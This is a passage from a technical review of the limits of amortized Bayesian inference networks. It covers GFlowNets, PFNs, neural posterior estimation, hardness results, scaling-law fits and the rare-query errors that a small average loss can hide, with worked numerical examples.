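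da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, prove that this rules out some targets. In their demonstration, the starting graph has eight nodes with three neighbours each. Adding one edge gives a graph with score 0.1, and adding another gives a different graph with score 0.9. The GFlowNet produced each half of the time, so both probabilities were wrong by 0.4, and this error stayed constant throughout training.

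With both probabilities fixed at 0.5 and training samples drawn from the network itself, the average trajectory-balance loss is lowest at Z = 0.6, where it equals 1.21. A network that could distinguish the two edges would reach zero loss at the correct Z of 1. The remaining loss is a simple case of what Hu and colleagues call parameterization incompleteness.

The limitation depends on the objects being built. Under mild conditions, the same type of network can represent any distribution over trees. For other graphs, da Silva and colleagues propose giving the network a description of the graph that each possible edge would produce. Their modified GFlowNet correctly learned the probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. It would still fail if the two resulting graphs had identical descriptions, and it has to process every candidate graph at each step.

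### Prior-data fitted networks with more data in the context

Users can give a PFN more data in its input, or context, without retraining it. Nagler analyses how its error changes as the context grows while the weights stay fixed. He measures the error against the data-generating distribution and divides it into variance, which is how much the prediction changes between random datasets of the same size, and bias, which is how far the average prediction is from the truth.

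The prediction's variance vanishes if each data point's influence shrinks as the dataset size n grows. Transformers have this property because their attention weights, which determine how much each data point contributes, add up to one. For a one-layer transformer with bounded weights, Nagler proves that the prediction's random deviation shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, regardless of how well the network was trained.

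Bias is harder to remove. For example, a much simpler predictor that averages the labels of all data points within a fixed distance of the query is biased if the true probability varies within that distance. More data reduce its variance but not this bias. Nagler proves that a predictor whose bias vanishes for a rich enough class of distributions must eventually ignore all data points except those very near the query. Attention gives more weight to similar points, but distant points always keep some influence, so the bias generally converges to a nonzero value.

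He checked this on TabPFN, a PFN for tabular data trained on datasets of up to about 1,000 rows. On 500 simulated datasets with five features, the variance fell in proportion to 1/n. The squared bias fell until about n = 1,000, then levelled off. When he passed the network only the nearest neighbours of each query, the bias kept falling beyond that point, but the variance was slightly higher.

Nagler shows that, with a suitable prior, the exact posterior predictive converges to the best approximation of the truth that the prior allows. If that approximation is exact, the remaining bias comes from the network, and a PFN with fixed weights can move away from its target posterior as users give it more data.

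### A transformer built to compute a posterior predictive

Nagler's result does not establish how close a transformer can come for datasets of moderate size. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, answer this for Gaussian process regression by choosing a transformer's weights by hand. Here the posterior predictive is Gaussian, and computing its mean and variance for n data points requires solving a system of n linear equations.

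The construction solves the system by Richardson iteration, which starts at zero and repeatedly corrects the current value by a fixed fraction of the error in the equations. Each attention layer performs one correction. For example, given a single observation with value 1, prior variance 1 and noise variance 0.25, the exact predictive mean at the same location is 1/1.25, or 0.8. With a step size of 0.5, successive layers give 0.5, 0.688, 0.758 and 0.784, and each layer reduces the error to 37.5% of its previous value.

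A small network then turns the mean and variance into probabilities for C bins. Here Kang and colleagues use the universal approximation theorem, since this conversion is a continuous function of two numbers. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. For a transformer with L layers, it is at most of order

e^(−(1−ρ)L) + δ + 1/C + tail

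Here ρ is between 0 and 1 and depends on the data, δ is the error of the small network, and the tail is the probability that the answer falls outside the range of the bins. Each term has its own remedy, so adding bins does not reduce the error caused by a transformer having too few layers.

The number of data points, n, affects the first term. With four observations at the same location, a step size of 0.5 multiplies the error by −1.125 at each layer, so the calculation diverges. A step size that suits small datasets can therefore fail on larger ones. Dividing the attention weights by their sum restores stability, but the equations still become harder to solve as n grows. For a common type of Gaussian process, Kang and colleagues prove that a number of layers roughly proportional to n is enough to keep the error below a fixed level, but they do not claim that practical PFNs need this many.

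They also trained transformers with a similar structure but adjustable weights. The distance from the exact answer fell as they increased the layers from 2 to 32 and the bins from 16 to 256. Without normalised attention, a network trained on 64 to 128 data points made much larger errors outside that range, while the normalised version stayed stable between 40 and 200 points. At a fixed depth, the error still rose with larger datasets. These experiments show that training can find good weights in a network designed around the solution, but not that it finds them in an ordinary transformer.

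*Transformer Architectures as Complete Bayes Processes* (Yang, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, proves more generally that a transformer performs exact Bayesian inference if its output, combined with the distribution of the data, reproduces the model's joint distribution. Only the posterior satisfies that condition, so the theorem assumes nearly everything it concludes. Yang acknowledges that the theorem doesn't show that any trained transformer meets the condition.

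### Posteriors that need very large networks

Gaussian process regression is a favourable case because a known method solves the equations in a number of steps that grows only as a power of n. But small networks cannot represent every possible function. The earlier panel of forty tests has 2^40 possible patterns of results, so there are 2^(2^40) ways to assign "yes" or "no" to the patterns. A network with W weights of 16 bits each has at most 2^(16W) settings, so it needs at least about 69 billion weights to be able to represent every assignment. For 100 tests, the number rises to about 8 × 10^28.

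In practice, a short program specifies the model, so the posterior is not an arbitrary function. But complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that a short program for simulating data does not guarantee a small network for inference.

*The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Inference Using Bayesian Belief Networks* (Cooper, 1990) proved that exact inference is NP-hard in Bayesian networks, models that specify each variable's probability given a few others. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. One such problem is satisfiability, which means finding values for true-or-false variables that meet a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true".

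Satisfiability is easy to write as an inference problem. The model sets 100 variables by fair coin flips. For each possible three-part condition on those variables, about 1.3 million in all, a further variable records whether the condition holds. Simulating from this model is trivial. A query fixes certain conditions as true, and the posterior is then uniform over the settings of the 100 variables that meet them all.

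Dagum and Luby (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks Is NP-Hard*, showed that approximating the probabilities is NP-hard too, even if errors of up to 0.49 are allowed. A network with that accuracy could be used to find a solution one variable at a time. The first query is for the probability that the first variable is true, given the conditions. If the network's answer is above one half, the correct probability cannot be zero, so some solution has that variable true. Otherwise some solution has it false. That value is added to the query for the next variable, and so on. After 100 queries, the final values are a solution if one exists, and fail to meet the conditions if none does.

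Amortization allows training to take as long as necessary, but this probably doesn't avoid the difficulty, because the finished network still has to be small. A general result in *Some Connections Between Nonuniform and Uniform Complexity Classes* (Karp and Lipton, 1980) implies that if networks of polynomial size (a size that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of variables) could solve satisfiability, many classes of problems that theorists believe to be distinct would be the same. So unless these classes are the same, no amount of training can make a polynomial-size network accurate on every query of this kind.

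This conclusion concerns worst-case queries. Exact inference is fast in Bayesian networks whose connections form a tree, and it may be easy in many models used in science for other reasons. A learned network could also fail on the hard queries and still have a small average error if they are rare under λ.

### A posterior that is easy to simulate and infeasible to compute

Cryptography gives examples where the average error is also large. A one-way function is easy to compute, but no polynomial-size network can recover the input from the output for more than a negligible share of random inputs. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, though much of modern cryptography assumes they do. Multiplying two large primes is a well-known candidate for ordinary computers. Multiplying 53 by 61 is quicker than finding the factors of 3,233. When the primes have several hundred digits, no publicly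 known method can feasibly factor their product on existing computers.

Suppose a program draws a random secret s and computes x = f(s), and a network is trained to output the posterior over s given x. If f never gives the same output for two different secrets, then x determines s, so the posterior puts all its probability on a single value and the lowest possible log loss is zero. The program can generate unlimited correct training pairs, each with almost no computation.

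No feasible network comes near that minimum. Suppose every feasible network samples the correct secret with an average probability of at most 2^−40. Because −log is convex, the average log loss is at least −log(2^−40), or 27.7 nats. Since the posterior has zero entropy, this is also a lower bound on the average KL divergence. Training from a score works no better, because the score is 1 for the correct secret and 0 for all others (or a tiny constant, to keep it positive), so it provides no useful signal until a sampler happens to produce the secret.

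Yes-or-no questions can be equally hard. In *A Hard-Core Predicate for All One-Way Functions*, Goldreich and Levin (1989) consider a query that also specifies a random set of positions in the secret's binary form and asks whether the number of ones at those positions is odd. They prove that if f is one-way, no feasible method does noticeably better than chance. The correct conditional probability is always 0 or 1, while the best answer a feasible network can give is about 0.5. That answer is well calibrated, since half of the secrets have an odd count, but it is wrong by about 0.5 on every query.

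*Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) extends this type of result to a widely used method. A diffusion model generates images or other data by gradually removing noise. Users often want samples that also agree with a measurement, such as a blurred version of the image, which means sampling from a posterior. If one-way functions exist, then for some distributions, ordinary sampling is provably fast but every algorithm for posterior sampling takes more than polynomial time. Under the stronger assumption that some one-way functions take exponential time to invert, rejection sampling is close to the best possible method in the worst case. It draws samples without using the measurement and keeps those that agree with it.

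None of this contradicts convergence in the limit. If the secret has 100 binary digits, a table with 2^100 entries can hold the correct answer to every query, and a large enough network can reproduce the table. For a fixed problem, the error can therefore still go to zero as compute grows without bound. Hardness describes how the necessary compute grows with the size of the problem. If search is the best method, each extra digit doubles the necessary compute, so ten times the compute adds only about three digits. Until compute reaches the necessary level, the error may hardly fall, so we can infer little from the limit about any network that developers can build.

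### Extra computation for each query

When a query arrives, developers can also start from the network's output and optimise the distribution for that query alone. This takes more compute but can remove the amortization gap. Margossian and Blei recommend this refinement for models in which a shared function cannot match the separate fits. *ELPAC* (2026), which infers the stage and subtype of a patient's disease, tries between 1 and 50 refinement steps per patient. After 50 steps, the stage estimates followed the true stages more closely than the network's first estimates did in every simulated test, while the subtype estimates stayed much the same. However, refinement within the same output family does not affect the approximation gap, so the variance of 0.19 in the Gaussian example would remain.

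Importance sampling can correct both gaps. It draws samples from the network's output q and weights each in proportion to p/q, where p is the target posterior. Computing these weights requires only the unnormalised score. As the number of samples grows, the weighted results converge to p, provided that q gives some probability to everything p does. Ko and Domke offer importance sampling as an optional step that improves their Gaussian approximations.

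The number of samples needed depends heavily on q. In the two-variable example, 1,000 samples from the forward-KL fit are equivalent to about 190 from the true posterior. The reverse-KL fit is too narrow, so rare samples from its tails receive enormous weights, and the variance of the weights is infinite. *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2018) shows that the necessary number is typically about e^KL(p to q). Correcting a divergence of one nat therefore takes few samples, but correcting the 27.7 nats of the one-way function would take about a trillion per query. No correction method avoids this kind of computational burden, because a polynomial-size network followed by a polynomial amount of refinement is still a polynomial computation, and the hardness results apply to the combination.

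## What finite training leaves undone

Even if a network of practical size can closely represent the target posterior, developers still have to find its weights with a limited number of simulated examples and training steps, which leaves estimation error and optimisation error. A network that learns from an unnormalised score can also miss a region of likely hypotheses while its training loss falls almost to zero.

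### How many simulations accuracy takes

Frazier, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Statistical Accuracy of Neural Posterior and Likelihood Estimation*, developed a theory of estimation error in NPE. Let n be the number of observations in the real dataset and N the number of simulated datasets in the training set. The network receives only a few summaries of each dataset, such as averages or quantiles. The theory rests on these assumptions:

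- As n grows, the summaries of the observed data settle around fixed values, usually with an error of about 1/√n. Large deviations are rare in both the real and the simulated summaries.
- Some parameter value lets the model reproduce those fixed values, and the prior gives enough probability to its neighbourhood.
- A small change in the summaries causes only a small change in the target posterior and in the network output.
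- At those fixed values, the expected KL divergence from the target posterior to the network output is at most γ², where γ shrinks to zero as N grows.

Under these assumptions, nearly all the probability in the network output falls on parameter values that reproduce the observed summaries to within a distance of order 1/√n + γ. The first term is roughly the width of the exact posterior, and the second comes from the network. If γ is much smaller than 1/√n, and the target posterior is close to a correctly calibrated Gaussian, then so is the network output. To stay equally small relative to 1/√n, γ must be ten times smaller for 10,000 observations than for 100.

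The assumption about γ is that the network converges at the point of interest, which is close to what a sceptic would want proved. A consistency theorem in *AIM* (2026), a method for models in which subjects move between states, also assumes that the KL divergence vanishes.

To find out how quickly γ shrinks, Frazier and colleagues assume the best rate that any method can guarantee when all we know about the posterior density is its smoothness. Apart from logarithmic factors, the rate is

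γ ≈ N^(−β/(2β+d))

Here β is roughly the number of times one can differentiate the density, and d is the number of parameters plus the number of summaries. Frazier and colleagues know of no proof that commonly used networks reach this rate. They consider it a reasonable assumption because NPE has been accurate in practice.

The exponent can be derived from a simple estimator that divides the d-dimensional space of parameters and summaries into cells of width w and fits a smooth curve to the density in each cell. Each cell contains about N × w^d simulations, so its random error is about 1/√(N × w^d). The curve's approximation error is about w^β. Wider cells reduce the random error but increase the approximation error. The two are equal when w = N^(−1/(2β+d)), which gives a total error of about N^(−β/(2β+d)).

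With β = 2 and d = 10, the exponent is −1/7, so halving γ takes 2^7, or 128, times as many simulations, and cutting it to a tenth takes ten million times as many. The bound on the KL divergence is γ², so it halves with about 11 times as many simulations. The total variation distance limits the error in the probabilities that users receive. It is at most √(KL/2), so its bound shrinks in proportion to γ.

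More structure in the posterior gives faster rates:

| What holds for the target posterior | Rate of γ | Simulations needed to halve γ |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness β = 2, with d = 10 | N^(−1/7) | 128 times as many |
| Smoothness β equal to d | N^(−1/3) | 8 times as many |
| It is a mixture of a limited number of Gaussians, and the network outputs such mixtures | N^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |

For the Gaussian mixtures, the rate does not depend on d. In the other two cases, it depends heavily on the smoothness β, which is usually unknown. For 5 parameters, 10 summaries, 1,000 observations and β = 10, Frazier and colleagues calculate that NPE needs about 178,000 simulations. With β = 2, the same formula gives about 180 trillion. Both figures leave out constants and logarithms.

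In their experiments with a model of microscopic impurities in steel, the network's estimates improved with more simulations, as expected. With 1,000 observations and 1,000 simulations, its 80% credible intervals for the impurity rate were too wide and contained the true value 97% of the time. The figure was 84% with about 32,000 simulations and 80% with a million. Approximate Bayesian computation, an older method that keeps the parameters whose simulated data resemble the observations, took more than ten million simulations on the same problem.

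In another model, with four parameters, seven summaries and 5,000 observations, the improvement stopped. The estimated KL divergence fell from 4.84 nats with 5,000 simulations to 1.79 with about 354,000, but it was still 1.77 with 25 million. Frazier and colleagues do not isolate the cause. It could be a limited output family, an imperfect training run or a bias in the estimate of the divergence, none of which more simulations would fix.

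### Guarantees for a finite number of simulations

The results so far describe a limit in which n and N both grow. Li and Tang (2026), in *Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-asymptotic Guarantees*, prove bounds that hold for a particular N. They train one network to summarise the data and another to turn the summary into a posterior. Their measure of error, the squared maximum mean discrepancy, blurs two distributions slightly and compares the results. With a blur of width h and k parameters, the average error over simulated datasets is, with probability at least 1 − 1/N, at most of order

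ε + T × log(N) / (N × h^k)

The term ε is the approximation error, and T measures how large and flexible the networks are. A larger network can reduce ε but increases T, so enlarging the network without adding simulations can loosen the bound.

Li and Tang also address a difficulty that Frazier and colleagues avoid by choosing the summaries in advance. A raw dataset of 1,000 readings has 1,000 dimensions, and the general theory suggests that N must grow exponentially with n for such inputs. But if the readings are independent, a short summary may be enough. In exponential families, which include the Gaussian and the Poisson, averages of a few functions of the readings contain all the data's information about the parameters. In many other smooth models, the posterior is close to a Gaussian when n is large, so a good estimate of the parameters contains nearly all of that information.

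In both settings, Li and Tang prove that the number of simulations, N, only has to grow as a power of the number of observations, n, though that power can be large. With one parameter and one number per observation, their large-sample result requires N of order n^3.5 to bring a rescaled error down to order (log n)/n. For 1,000 observations, that is about 30 billion simulations, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They say the exponent in their exponential-family result is probably conservative.

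Li and Tang's proof assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss on the N simulations, so their bound has no term for optimisation error. The bound also holds only on average across datasets. For a particular dataset, they add a refinement step that runs more simulations close to the observed data.

### Reading a loss curve

These bounds contain constants that developers cannot calculate for a real problem. What they can do is plot the loss against training compute and fit a scaling law, usually of the form

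L = E + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the average log loss on new examples, C is the training compute, and E, A and α are fitted constants. As C grows, the second term approaches zero and L approaches E.

The early scaling laws were fitted to language models. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used power laws without a constant term. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) added a constant term, E, and gave network size and training data separate terms, with exponents of 0.34 and 0.28. With compute split optimally between the two, these exponents imply an α of about 0.15, so halving L − E takes about 90 times as much compute.

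An inference network's expected log loss L is the average entropy of the target posterior plus the average KL divergence, so if E is that entropy, L − E equals the average KL divergence. A loss curve that falls to E then shows convergence on average, though the network may still make large errors on rare queries, as the next section explains.

The E from a fitted curve, however, is only the level at which the loss appears to settle. In the disease test, the average entropy is 0.033 nats, but a network that by mistake never receives the test result cannot get its loss below 0.056. Its loss curve could still follow the scaling law perfectly with E = 0.056. L − E would then go to zero and the mistake would not show in the curve, even though the average KL divergence never falls below 0.023 nats.

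Estimates of E are also sensitive to noise, because they extrapolate beyond the data. Suppose the loss is 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50 at compute levels of 1, 10 and 100. The second drop, 0.10, is half the first. Under the scaling law, each further tenfold increase in compute must halve the drop again, so the remaining drops add up to 0.10 and the estimate of E is 0.40. If the last measurement were 0.49 or 0.51, the estimate would be 0.36 or 0.44 respectively. An error of 0.01 in that measurement therefore changes the estimate by about 0.04.

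Hoffmann and colleagues' influential fit estimated E at 1.69 nats per token. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed much of the original data from a published plot and obtained 1.82. With the new exponents, halving L − E takes about 50 times as much compute, rather than about 90 times. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling and found that most leave out details needed to reproduce their fits.

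A loss curve can still provide evidence against convergence. If the modeller can calculate the entropy independently, as in the disease test, and the loss levels off above it, the model has a persistent error.

### Fresh simulations and fixed datasets

Bengio and colleagues argue that compute is the only limit on their inference network, because its training examples are synthetic. This is largely right about one kind of error, overfitting. If every training step uses newly simulated examples, the network cannot lower its loss by memorising them, and each step follows an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the true average loss.

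With a fixed dataset, more compute can make the answers worse. Suppose a hospital has the results of forty tests for each of 100,000 real patients, and nearly every patient has a unique pattern of results. A large network can learn to give each patient's actual diagnosis a probability close to one. Its training loss then falls below the conditional entropy of the diagnosis given the test results, but no method can achieve an average loss that low on new patients. For a new patient, the same network may give 99.9% to the wrong diagnosis, for a loss of at least 6.9 nats.

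Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied this situation for language models in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. With a fixed amount of text, training for more passes or with a larger network eventually increased the loss on new text. They prevented this by using weight decay, a penalty on large weights, at about 30 times the usual strength. The loss then fell steadily as network size increased, following a power law towards a limit. But averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks gave a clearly lower limit on the same data. The entropy of the text is the same for both methods, so the higher limit must include error that better training can remove.

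Scientists who use NPE often have the same problem as the hospital. When one run of a climate or astrophysics simulator takes hours, running new simulations for every training step is impractical, so they store a fixed set and reuse it. The advantage of unlimited data therefore depends on how fast the simulator runs.

### Where gradient descent stops

Even with unlimited fresh examples, training may not reach the best weights. Gradient descent makes small changes to the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. It can slow down or stop wherever the slope is close to zero.

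A network with two weights can show this. Suppose its output is a × b, the correct output is 1, and the loss is (ab − 1)². If both weights start at 0.01 and the step size is 0.01, the loss is still 0.99 after 100 steps. It falls to half its initial value at about step 210 and reaches 0.01 about 80 steps later. Someone who fitted a scaling law to the first 100 steps would conclude that E is close to 1, although the true minimum is zero.

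The result also depends on where training starts. If a starts at 0.01 and b at −0.01, gradient descent shrinks both weights towards zero, where the slope is zero and the loss stays at 1. Random noise would eventually push this small network away from that point, but there is no general guarantee that it will do so in a large network within a practical time.

A guarantee for all networks and all data is almost certainly impossible. Blum and Rivest (1992) proved in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network Is NP-Complete* that even deciding whether a particular three-unit network can fit a given set of examples is NP-hard. Positive results must therefore restrict the network, the data or both.

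McNamara, Loper and Regier (2025), in *Globally Convergent Variational Inference*, prove a global convergence result for NPE. They first ignore the weights and treat the network as an arbitrary function from queries to output numbers. If those numbers are the natural parameters of a Gaussian or another exponential family, the average forward KL divergence is strictly convex in the function, so it has at most one minimum.

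The loss is not convex in the weights, so the proof uses the neural tangent kernel to relate changes in the weights to changes in the function. The kernel measures how much a weight change that alters the output for one query also alters the output for another. It normally changes during training, but it approaches a fixed limit as a two-layer network becomes wider. Gradient descent on the weights then behaves almost like descent on the convex problem over functions. For any tolerance, there is a training time at which the loss of a sufficiently wide network is within that tolerance of the minimum.

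The theorem does not give the network width needed, and it assumes infinitely small steps along the exact gradient of the average loss. The minimum is the best function for the chosen output family, so any error caused by that choice remains. The proof does not cover normalizing flows or transformers, although McNamara and colleagues report near-global solutions for various architectures and conjecture that weaker conditions are enough.

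No comparable result exists for the reverse KL divergence, which can have several local minima even with Gaussian outputs. For example, suppose the target has two equal peaks at −3 and 3, each with variance 1, and the network outputs a Gaussian with variance 1 and an adjustable mean. The forward divergence has a single minimum, with the mean at 0. The reverse divergence has two, near −3 and 3, each of which leaves out half of the posterior, and the initial mean determines which one training reaches.

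### Regions that the sampler never visits

In that example, the network can only output distributions with one peak, so some error is unavoidable. A network that can represent every peak may still miss one if it trains on its own samples, as GFlowNets often do.

Suppose the hypotheses fall into two regions. The scores in region A add up to 1 and those in region B add up to 3, so B's posterior probability is 0.75. Early in training, the network finds A and learns the relative probabilities within it perfectly. But it gives B a total probability of one in a million, and it estimates Z, the sum of all scores, as 1 instead of 4.

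The trajectory-balance loss is practically zero for every hypothesis in A. In B, the network's probability times Z is too small by a factor of three million, so the loss there is (log 3,000,000)², or about 222. But the network draws from B only once in a million samples, so the average loss is only about 0.0002. A check of 10,000 samples has a 99% chance of including none from B, and the measured loss is then essentially zero. Yet the KL divergences between the network's output and the posterior, taken in both directions, add up to 11.2 nats.

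The training samples almost never reach B, so the coverage factor in Hu and colleagues' bound is 500,000 here, and the bound comes to 15.8 nats. A developer who doesn't know about B can't calculate the factor.

More training helps only once samples from B start to appear. With 1,000 samples per step, the first would take about 1,000 steps on average. But if reaching B requires 40 particular binary choices and the network starts by choosing at random, only about one sample in a trillion comes from B, and the first would take about a billion steps at the same batch size.

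Training on simulated pairs is much less prone to this failure, because the simulator draws hypotheses from B as often as the model implies. Missing B would add 9.8 nats to the log loss for this query. Mittal and colleagues trained networks to find the centres of two clusters, a problem in which swapping the cluster labels gives an equally valid answer. Samples from the networks trained on the forward divergence included both orders, while samples from those trained on the reverse divergence included only one. They observed this advantage only in low-dimensional problems.

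### Looking for missing regions

Trajectory balance can use training samples from any source, so developers can include samples beyond the network's current output. In the example, if a tenth of the training samples came from a sampler that reaches B half the time, the average loss would rise from 0.0002 to about 11, and the coverage factor would fall from 500,000 to 10. The error would then be visible, and training could correct it. However, it is hard to build such a sampler without knowing where B is.

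One common method is a replay buffer, which stores earlier samples for reuse so that the network does not forget regions it has already found. *Discrete diffusion samplers and bridges* (2026) describes two extensions, one that assigns different sampling probabilities to the stored samples and one that moves them towards higher-scoring regions with a few MCMC steps. *Data-to-Energy Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) reports that training only on the network's own samples is insufficient for complex, high-dimensional targets. In most of its experiments, 80% of the training samples come from a refined buffer. *Reinforced sequential Monte Carlo for amortised sampling* (2025) surveys such methods and credits Monte Carlo exploration with improving training efficiency, mode coverage, or both.

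MCMC steps do not easily cross a wide region of low scores. Tempering makes this easier by raising every score to the power 1/T, where T is a temperature above one. If the scores between A and B are lower by a factor of e^20 (about 485 million), a temperature of 4 reduces that factor to e^5 (about 148). Erives, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Continuously Tempered Diffusion Samplers*, explore in this way across a range of temperatures to choose the points at which to train, and report that the wider exploration improves the final sampler.

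The extra sampler can help a lot when it suits the problem. In *Flow Annealed Importance Sampling Bootstrap*, Midgley, Stimper and colleagues (2023) trained a normalizing flow on the possible shapes of a small molecule, alanine dipeptide, using only its energy function. They combined a replay buffer with annealed importance sampling, which moves samples gradually from the network's distribution towards the target. This gave better results than training on samples from a molecular simulation, with 100 times fewer evaluations of the target.

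Replay can also contribute to the problem it is meant to solve. *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026) finds that language models trained as GFlowNets tend to collapse onto texts with the same openings and similar lengths. It attributes this partly to replay, which shifts the training distribution towards high-scoring texts. The paper proposes choosing stored texts for diversity and range of length as well as score, and tests this together with a modified loss on five tasks, using models of up to 32 billion parameters.

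Changing the sampler during training can also partly undo a weight update that reduced the loss on the current samples. Hu and colleagues prove that their convergence rates still hold if the quantity ρ = C_ω × K / √λ stays below one. Here C_ω measures how strongly the loss reacts to a change in the sampler, K how far the sampler moves in response to each update, and λ how clearly the slope of the loss reveals the errors that small weight changes could correct. Fixed exploration, tempering and replay can lower C_ω, and slower changes to the sampler lower K. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet verified these conditions, or adequate coverage, for neural networks in practice. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026) notes that researchers working on GFlowNets and similar samplers treat exploration empirically.

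In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues compare training to mapping mountains with only an altimeter, and concede that without visiting every spot "there is never any guarantee" of finding all the mountains. Examining every possible theory would take more compute than anyone could provide. They suggest giving the system all existing human theories as starting points. This ensures that the system considers those theories, but it may still miss better ones.

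They also propose confidence intervals for what they call computational uncertainty, the part of the error that more training could remove. They offer these mainly for the milder problem where the network has found a mode but has its shape slightly wrong. In the two-region example, an interval based on the errors in the training samples would be very narrow, because nearly all of those samples come from A, where the network is correct.

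## Why a small average error allows large errors on particular queries

A training loss is an average over queries, and most of the guarantees in the previous section also concern averages. A small average error limits how many queries can have large errors, but gives little information about which ones do.

### From an average to a share of queries

Take a yes-or-no query with correct probability p and network output q. The earlier limit of √(KL/2) on the total variation distance, known as Pinsker's inequality, then becomes

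KL(p to q) ≥ 2(p − q)²

To prove the inequality, we can subtract the right side from the left. The slope of the difference with respect to q is (q − p) × [1/(q(1 − q)) − 4]. Since q(1 − q) is at most 1/4, the factor in square brackets is never negative, so the difference never falls as q moves away from p in either direction. The difference is zero at q = p, so it is never negative.

An error above δ thus costs more than 2δ² nats. Markov's inequality limits how often that can happen. If a quantity is never negative, the share of cases in which it exceeds some level is at most its average divided by that level. Together, the two inequalities give

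share of queries with an error above δ ≤ average KL divergence / (2δ²)

With an average error of 0.0001 nats and δ = 0.1, the share is at most 0.5%. This limit can't be much lower. A network that answers 0.6 instead of 0.5 on 0.49% of queries, and is perfect on the rest, has an average error of almost exactly 0.0001 nats.

An error below 0.1 can still be serious when the correct probability is small. Suppose a drug causes a dangerous reaction in one patient in 1,000, and the network puts the risk at one in 100,000. The network understates the risk by a factor of 100, but the KL divergence is only 0.0036 nats. An average of 0.0001 nats therefore allows errors like this on up to 2.8% of queries.

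### How little a rare query weighs

If the correct answer to a query is 0.5 and the network gives 0.01, the KL divergence is 1.6 nats. But if that query makes up one in a million of the training queries, it adds only 0.0000016 nats to the average loss. A test set of 100,000 random queries has a 90% chance of not containing it.

The bound guarantees an error of at most 0.1 on every query of that frequency only if the average KL divergence is below 0.00000002 nats, which is 5,000 times lower than 0.0001. If the divergence fell in inverse proportion to the number of training examples, reaching that level would take 5,000 times as many examples. If it fell with compute at the exponent of 0.15 derived earlier for language models, reaching that level would take about 5 × 10^24 times as much compute.

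A network that is too small to fit every query separately will be less accurate on the rare ones. Suppose it has to give the same answer to two queries. Query A makes up 99% of training and has a correct answer of 0.1, while query B makes up 1% and has a correct answer of 0.9. The average loss is lowest at a shared answer of 0.108, which is wrong by 0.008 on A and by 0.79 on B. Even in a larger network, a weight change that lowers the loss on B by one nat raises the average loss if it raises the loss on A by more than about 0.01 nats.

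Hülskamp and colleagues found errors of this kind when they compared PFNs with long MCMC runs on artificial tables whose labels came from small neural networks with random weights. The average difference was small, and most of it came from a small share of the inputs. The differences appeared on small datasets when training drew all sizes equally often, and on large datasets when training favoured small ones.

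MCMC is too slow for the priors behind current PFNs, so Hülskamp and colleagues instead measured how often independently trained networks disagreed about the most likely class. As they increased the number of training datasets beyond about 10,000, estimation error kept falling as expected, but disagreement on real tables fell only from 9.1% to 7.6% of predictions in one architecture and from 6.7% to 3.7% in another. Increasing the network from 1.5 million to 9 million weights lowered disagreement from 7.5% to 5.9%. They suggest that the inputs where the networks differ most are "plausibly" those rare under the prior. Some of the disagreement may be harmless, because two networks that output probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 choose different classes even though their outputs are nearly the same.

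### When use differs from training

*Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?* (2025) defines an amortized approximator only relative to a particular distribution, from which its queries must come. When the queries in use follow a different distribution, let w be the largest ratio of a query's probability in use to its probability in training. The share of badly answered queries in use is then at most w times their share in training. If up to 0.5% of training queries are answered badly and w is 200, this bound is 100%, so it gives no information. A hospital unit can reach this value of w by accepting only patients with a pattern of results that one person in 200 has, even if the disease, the tests and the population stay the same.

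The worst case occurs when use favours exactly the queries that the network answers badly. More generally,

average error in use = average error in training + covariance

The covariance, taken over the training queries, is between the network's error on a query and how many times more often that query occurs in use than in training. It is zero if the network is equally accurate on every query, and negative if the queries that are more common in use tend to be ones the network answers well. Hülskamp and colleagues derive a version of this formula for PFNs and call the covariance the transport term. They measure error against a predictor that knows the true distribution behind each dataset, so even exact Bayesian inference can have a transport term. Nobody has yet measured the term for PFNs.

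The formula fails for queries that never occur in training, including data that the assumed model cannot produce. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software package for amortized inference, notes that MCMC still targets the assumed model's posterior for such queries, but a network can drift away from it. The network's answers can then reflect its training distribution and architecture, and may not correspond to any Bayesian update of the model.

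The measured effects of such shifts vary widely. In *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) trained networks to estimate 20 regression coefficients and tested them on data with different kinds of noise. Skewed noise had little effect. With an uneven mixture of two kinds of noise, the squared error of their transformer rose from 1.72 to 3.36, while its 95% intervals still contained the true value 95.5% of the time. They attribute the high coverage partly to wide intervals. The paper is unclear about which kinds of noise the training data included, so these figures may understate the effect of noise that is new to the network.

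*Amortized Inference for Causal Structure Learning* (2022) tested a network that infers which variables cause which others, changing the causal graphs, the mechanisms and the noise in turn. With linear mechanisms, accuracy hardly fell. On simulated gene networks, the network did better under some shifts than on its training distribution, as can happen when the covariance is negative. But these results are averages over the new queries, so the network could still have made large errors on a few of them.

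### Inputs longer than those in training

Some transformers respond predictably to a dataset longer than those in training. *Universal priors* (Cannella, Teh and colleagues, 2026) studies a problem like using a transformer to estimate the underlying accident rate of each of n drivers from their accident counts. The rates follow an unknown distribution, which the ideal network infers from all the counts and uses to improve each estimate.

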